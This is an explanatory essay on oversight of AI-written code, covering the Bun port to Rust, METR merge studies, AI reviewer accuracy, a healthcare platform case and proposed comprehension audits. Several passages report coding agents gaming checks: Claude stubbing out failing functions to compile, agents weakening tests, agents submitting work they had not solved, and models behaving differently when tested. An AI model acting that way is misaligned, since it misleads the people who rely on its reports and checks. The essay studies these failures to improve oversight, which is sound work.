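Some employees have said publicly that they read very little code. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in his 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). He also says that his fellow researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take real responsibility for work that models drive.

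Selsam does not recommend this. He warns in his essay that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so their behavior in tests is a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. He also works on methods for training models, where a researcher may learn more from an experiment's results than from its code. Engineers who maintain a product may read more code than he does.

Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, described a similar change, saying that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first has produced. Roon thought the change was recent, writing that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code." Roon wrote this in an informal social media post and didn't say how many people it describes.

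Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in January that AI wrote all of his code. In July he published "Steps of AI Adoption", which describes how organizations hand over more work to agents, and wrote that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4." In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, organizations at step 3 rely on automatic reviews and on controls over what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands may be running.

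Managing by exception means a person looks at the work when something signals a problem. It works for crashes and failing tests, but not for silent defects like the refund mistake.

Cherny's steps describe how a company organizes its work, and individual engineers at Anthropic may still read a lot. He also has a professional stake in wider use of agents. People with unusual habits or strong views are probably more likely to post about them, so a few accounts like these can't show what a typical engineer does. Still, some people at the companies that know these agents best have largely stopped reading the code, and at least one of them is worried about it.

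Anthropic also warned in its report that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development." The report quoted an employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Press reports made the warning more definite. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* said that human review had already become the constraint, while HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* said only that some people felt it was becoming one. If review does hold up development, some code is still waiting for a person to look at it. Anthropic could reduce the delay by helping people review faster or by asking them to review less. It already runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, which could serve either purpose.

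### One engineer and a million new lines

A project at Anthropic shows how quickly an agent's output can exceed what one person can read. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and that Claude Code is built on. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted to prevent a kind of memory error that Rust's compiler rejects.

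*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that porting Bun from Zig to Rust took 11 days, with one engineer monitoring about 64 copies of Claude at the peak. The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which probably includes comments. The table shows how much time one person would have to spend reading to keep up with Claude's porting, assuming a rate of 500 lines an hour.

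| What the person reads | Total lines | Lines per day | Hours of reading per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Zig code | 535,496 | 48,700 | 97 |
| The lines added by the port | 1,009,272 | 91,800 | 184 |
| Both, side by side | 1,544,768 | 140,400 | 281 |

The exact reading rate hardly matters. To finish even the original code in 11 eight-hour days, Sumner would have had to read about 6,100 lines an hour, or 1.7 lines a second. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest, and each minute's output would have taken 2.6 hours to read at the assumed rate of 500 lines an hour.

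The reading could have taken longer than 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, one person working 40 hours a week could read all the added lines in about 50 weeks. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. By that estimate, reading everything would still have kept about two-thirds of the labor saving. But the job would have taken most of a year instead of less than two weeks, so anyone who also wants the speed has to accept code that no person has read.

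### What Sumner checked instead

Sumner read "a lot of the code", comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, though he doesn't say what share of it. He also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for signs of trouble. At one point, Claude was getting code to compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the instructions so that the AI reviewers would reject such workarounds, and they stopped appearing within a few hours. He didn't repair the stand-ins by hand. One change to the instructions can fix a problem in many files at once, so it is a better use of an engineer's time than correcting lines individually.

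For the rest, he relied mainly on automatic checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the diff and looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions. Bun's large set of tests was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could run on both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were running. He delayed the official release for further checks.

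The port still introduced 19 known bugs in code that had worked before, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line in the Zig version updated a list of files and checked the result. The Rust version put the update inside a debug check, which Rust removes from the finished program, so the update disappeared too. The program worked in debug mode and failed only in the version that users would run. The two lines are nearly identical, so a person comparing them could easily have approved the change.

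A human reader would have had a better chance of catching another of the regressions. The agent had set a limit too low, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A comment next to the number described it as a "stand-in" until a later phase of the work, which would have given a reader good reason to ask whether that phase had happened.

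Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But the 19 include only the regressions somebody has found, and Sumner works for the company whose model did the port. He wrote that Claude Code had run on the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed." Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than any official release. This outside evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had switched, but it doesn't show how many mistakes remain.

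The port was also unusually easy to check without reading the code, because the old program already defined what the new one should do and years of work had gone into the tests. The music school has no earlier program that handles refunds correctly and no test that covers them, so its developer would have to work out the right totals before copying Sumner's approach.

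## Can tests and AI reviewers replace human reading?

Sumner could merge a port that nobody had read in full because Bun's tests compared it with a program that already worked. Some developers think most teams could do something similar and should stop treating line-by-line reading as the standard.

### The case for reading less

On this view, a team wants software that does what its users need, and reading the code is only one way to check that. It isn't very reliable, since people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent defects. A test with the right input would expose any of those defects every time it ran. Tests and AI reviewers can also check every change without getting tired, and a team that releases small changes can quickly revert one that turns out to be wrong.

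Programmers have stopped reading code before. Few today look at the machine instructions that a compiler produces when it translates their code. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, point to FORTRAN, a programming language from 1957 whose compiler replaced large amounts of handwritten machine code. Checking every instruction became less practical, so researchers developed other ways to gain confidence in compilers. They proved small compilers correct, wrote standard sets of test programs, and later found ways to check each translation against its source. They also generated random programs, ran them through several compilers and looked for differences in the results.

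Some industry leaders also want to rely less on code review. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026), who heads the DORA research program, urges engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review.

### What a compiler doesn't have to guess

Ferris and Bonilla think the comparison with compilers is useful but limited. Agents have to guess at unclear intent, they work in environments that change as they act, and they may modify their own tests.

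The problem with tests is easier to fix. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can weaken the test instead of fixing the code, but a team can deny the agent permission to edit important tests.

Unclear intent is much harder to deal with. A programming language has rules for what each statement should do, so researchers can prove that a translation is right, or at least notice when two compilers disagree. No such rules define what the music school means by totals that "handle refunds." Even if someone proved that the finished code leaves out refunds exactly as planned, it still wouldn't do what the school wants. Somebody has to say what the school wants in enough detail to check the code against it, and for many changes that may take as much thought as reading the code.

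Bodkin and colleagues go further and argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They also don't accept AI review as a substitute unless someone can show it is adequate. They write about companies that use AI to build more powerful AI, where a flaw in the code could carry over into a trained model and be expensive to remove.

That standard makes sense for such companies, but it is too strict for most software. A bookkeeper at the music school who can't read code could still reject a change after seeing a wrong total. Their approval would be worth something because they understand the outcome.

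### Passing the tests is not enough to get merged

If tests could replace reading, experienced maintainers should be willing to merge most code that passes them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

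The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others failed to fix the problem or broke something else, even though they passed the tests. These functional failures are the clearest evidence against relying on tests alone. Poor style does less immediate harm, but it makes the code harder for the next person to change.

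The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get feedback and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's agents may do better. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

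The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes, which also gives some support to the case for reading less. Their own projects had accepted this code, so human reviewers clearly disagree about what is good enough. But the maintainers rated 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready. When METR applied that more lenient standard to the agents too, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

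Agents did worse on larger changes in METR's *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the 15 pull requests that METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The staff found problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality. The human solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The larger size probably made the tasks harder, but the reviewers also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap.

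In both studies, people had written the tests. Tests that the agent writes are weaker evidence. Ferris and Bonilla cite research in which AI-written tests were less accurate and found fewer bugs when the model had seen incorrect code first. The music school's developer could avoid this by writing a test for refunds before the agent starts. The test would take a minute or two to write, but only a developer who had already thought of refunds as a risk would write it.

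The fact that an agent submitted its work is even weaker evidence that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work in all of its runs but, according to an independent check, solved the task in only 44% of them.

### How accurate are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer can miss a mistake or raise a false alarm, so describing its accuracy takes at least two numbers. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a mistake that the tests don't reveal. The AI reviewer flags 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the good ones.

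| | Faulty changes | Good changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Only 24% of the flagged changes are faulty, so people checking them would spend most of their time on false alarms. But they would read only an eighth of the 1,000 changes. If they fixed every mistake in those, 20 mistakes would get through. If they instead read all the changes and caught 39% of the mistakes, about 30 would get through. An AI reviewer with these invented rates would therefore help, as long as people followed up on what it flagged.

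A team can't easily find out whether its own AI reviewer is this good. One tempting measure is how often the AI agrees with a human reviewer. In an example from Jarmak, two graders judge 100 items, both pass 85, both reject 5, and they disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds impressive. But each passes 90 items, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

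kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two graders that passed everything would agree 100% of the time and catch nothing.

A small trial doesn't help much either, because mistakes are rare. If 2% of changes are faulty, a random sample of 100 contains about two faulty ones, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 known faulty changes, one miss lowers it by only 2.5 points. A team could collect known faulty changes from old bug reports or plant them, but planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

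*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review it, but also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, with fewer false reports. Current models are much more capable, so the exact figures are out of date, but the study supports using AI reviewers alongside people more than using them as replacements.

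Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer in the example misses 40% of the faulty changes independently, both will miss 16%, or 8 of the 50. If they miss exactly the same changes, 20 will still get through. Many teams use reviewers from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Starting the reviewer in a fresh session keeps it from inheriting the agent's reasoning, but if it sees only the refund diff and not what the school wants, it may have no way to detect the mistake.

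### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't review the code

Ferris and Bonilla did a case study of an operator who could not realistically fall back on reading the code. She had no formal training in software engineering, yet she used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice relies on for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and examined six months of project records.

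The operator described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent reviewed the change without seeing the earlier conversation. The operator then tried the change herself on a staging system, a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data.

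She could also ask new agents to audit larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control mainly where an agent's work would have lasting effects. She let agents write and review the code and didn't read it line by line, but she decided what went live and which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions.

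The operator also said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the project recreate the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the test failed. The music school's developer could do the same by changing the code to ignore refunds again and checking whether any test fails.

When an agent fixed a confirmed problem, it also looked for similar problems elsewhere, and the project gained a new test where appropriate. Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with four published security references that nobody had consulted when building the checks, and found that they covered 69 of 84 relevant items (82%). That is impressive for somebody without formal training, although the models may have learned from these references. The comparison shows only that a check existed for each covered item, not how well the check worked.

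Several of the checks turned out to be misleading.

| Check | What went wrong | What the operator could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, not that a usable backup existed | The data is safe |
| An audit | It stopped running without reporting a failure | The audit has found no problems |
| A report on the share of checks passed | It left out checks that returned no result | Nearly everything passes |
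| A monitor for failed work | It mistook long-running work for a failure and kept trying to repair it | The work has failed and needs repair |

The last failure was the most serious, because the repeated repairs disrupted the platform. The report's error is probably the easiest to overlook. If 90 of 100 checks pass and the other 10 stop returning results, a report that counts only the results received will show a 100% pass rate.

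The operator's approach worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, and worst for things she couldn't, such as whether a backup could be restored. A programmer who had read the backup monitor's code might have noticed that it never tried to restore anything. But restoring a backup and checking the result would have been more reliable, and it doesn't require reading any code.

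Ferris and Bonilla don't report how many faults the reviewing agents caught or missed, so we can't tell how accurate the agents were. They acknowledge that the reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code and could have shared its blind spots. The study also covers only one case, described by an operator who had helped create the system. It shows that somebody can build and run a working platform in this way, but not that the platform is as safe as one whose code people have read.

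### Has the quality of software suffered?

If tests and AI reviewers are poor substitutes for human reading, software quality should be getting worse where people read less of the code. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure quality in different ways.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. Adoption led to a large but temporary increase in output and a lasting increase in code complexity and static analysis warnings. The researchers' further analysis suggests that the added complexity and warnings later slowed the projects down.

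Complex code is harder to check even when it has no faults, so generating code quickly may make a project's future reviews more difficult. The study compared projects with and without Cursor, not projects that reviewed their code more or less carefully, so we can't tell whether better review would have prevented some of the complexity or reviewers would have accepted it anyway.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI assistance and others without it. New participants then developed the code further without AI. They took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the other code, and the researchers found no significant difference in quality overall.

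The two studies may both be right. The experiment covered one feature in a small application, whereas the Cursor study followed whole projects over months, long enough for small amounts of unnecessary complexity to build up. Neither provides much evidence about unread code, because the experiment didn't vary how carefully people checked what the AI had written.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that people who had adopted AI more fully reported more instability after release, as in 2024, although they also reported better code quality. The survey measured instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. TechTarget's *Google DORA* notes that DORA changed how it calculated these effects between the two years, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Harvey told TechTarget that he wasn't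 surprised to see speed improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

DORA also tested the argument that instability matters less when AI helps teams fix problems quickly, and found no sign that instability did less harm among people who used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. This counts against relying on fixing problems quickly instead of checking carefully, although a survey taken at one point in time can't show cause and effect.

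DORA's measure of AI adoption also makes the result hard to apply to reading. It combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it first, and how much they trust its output. A heavy user who checks everything could score lower than an equally heavy user who trusts AI more. The link with instability could therefore come from using AI, trusting it too readily, or something else the survey didn't account for. Most respondents were also describing older ways of working, since 61% said they never used AI as an agent.

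More recent figures look worse, but they come second-hand. *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, cites a 2026 report on about 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Over two years, the chance that a merged change would lead to an incident more than tripled, and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. The piece doesn't say whether the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed pull requests or in their share. If it is the number, and the total number of merged pull requests grew by more than that, the share without review fell. Many other things also changed over the same period, including the kind of work that teams gave to AI.

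By contrast, He and colleagues found that reverts stayed flat at the company that had moved much of its review to AI. None of this evidence isolates the effect of human reading, because teams that read less tend to differ in other ways too.

### How to find out whether human reading matters

A company could settle much of this with a randomized trial. All agent-written pull requests would go through the same tests and AI review, but a person would also have to read a randomly selected group of them before merging. At least at first, the company would leave out changes where a mistake could do serious harm.

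It would also need a fair way to count mistakes. Reverts and bug reports include only mistakes somebody noticed, so independent experts should closely examine a random sample of changes from both groups without knowing which ones a person had read. They should count the mistakes in the code as merged, including any the human reader added while trying to improve it.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 2% of changes contain a serious mistake when a person has read them, and 3% when nobody has, experts would need to examine about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it would have enough changes, but paying experts to examine 7,600 of them closely would be expensive. The company could reduce the cost by planting known mistakes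 in some changes, because it would then need fewer changes to have enough mistakes to compare. It would have to remove any uncaught planted mistakes before release.

This trial would miss any slow loss of understanding. If developers read only half of the changes, they may become worse at judging all of them, which would hurt both groups equally. To measure this loss, researchers would have to assign some whole teams to read more of the changes and others to read fewer for about a year, then test how well each team could repair or extend its own software.

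Even without an experiment, companies could learn which kinds of mistakes tend to get past AI reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to review past defects regularly and record how serious each one was, how long it took to find and how much human and automated review the code had received. The results would come late and wouldn't prove cause and effect.

### Where should people spend their attention?

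Teams have to decide what to read long before such results arrive. The most obvious approach is to choose by risk. Suppose the music school's developer has 40 agent-written changes in a week and time to check 10 of them. Ten affect billing, where a check saves 96 minutes on average by the earlier estimate, and the other 30 affect page layout, where it saves 3 minutes. Checking 10 changes at random would save about 4.4 hours on average, while checking the 10 billing changes would save 16 hours.

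This works only if the developer can tell which changes are risky. For example, a layout change could affect bills if it alters a date that the billing program reads. The developer should also check some "safe" changes at random. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of "safe" changes are faulty, or about 10% if their checks find only half of the mistakes.

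Many developers already review informally by risk, looking more closely at production code than at prototypes. The studies of these habits haven't measured whether developers judge the risks correctly, or how many mistakes get through in the code they decide to skim.

Another approach is to give people evidence that is easier to judge than a diff. Wang and colleagues suggest visual previews and interactive summaries, especially for users with little programming experience. The music school's agent could show the monthly total for every student who received a refund, next to the charges and refunds behind it. The school's bookkeeper would probably notice that a student who paid $40 and got it all back still had a total of $40. But the agent shouldn't choose which students to show, because it could pick only those without refunds.

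The opinion piece in Entrepreneur proposes a similar idea for whole releases, called verification coverage. Staff from product, engineering and finance would agree on the most important things customers do, such as paying for an order, and on the correct result for each. The team would then report how many of these it had tested from start to finish before a release. Managers would learn more about what the team had checked from this number than from the share of code that the tests run, since a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

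The healthcare operator got evidence from the staging system without reading code, but only about what she could see. Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of problem, and making sure that a rejection can stop a change. For example, an AI reviewer may correctly object to the refund code, but this helps little if the developer can merge the code without reading the objection.

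The most demanding proposal is for comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues designed for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, which might include hundreds of commits and many pull requests, and study it themselves. They would then question the people responsible, at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one staff member would have to show that they had understood it when the work was approved.

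The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. If the work failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until its staff had fixed the problem. Nobody would have to explain exactly why an AI model behaves as it does, since researchers generally don't know that yet.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits at a failure rate of 25%, and 90 at a rate of 5%. The audits are therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a few badly understood projects, unless the auditors have some idea where to look.

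Bodkin and colleagues want audits to come at short notice because staff might otherwise study the code just beforehand. They also want to protect individuals from punishment, so that staff can admit what they don't know. Commercial pressure seems harder to deal with, because a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to choose lenient auditors or weaken the consequences of failing. Bodkin and colleagues think outside mandates would be the best protection against this.

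An audit also tests whether people understand the code, not whether the code is right. The music school's developer could explain clearly that the program leaves out refunds, and why they thought it should. A good auditor might find the mistake by asking what happens to a student who gets a full refund, but they would have to think of that question, just as someone writing a test would have to think of that case.

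No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That is about 52 hours per audit, which may be reasonable for a change to how a company trains its most powerful model, but would be far too much for a music school's billing program.
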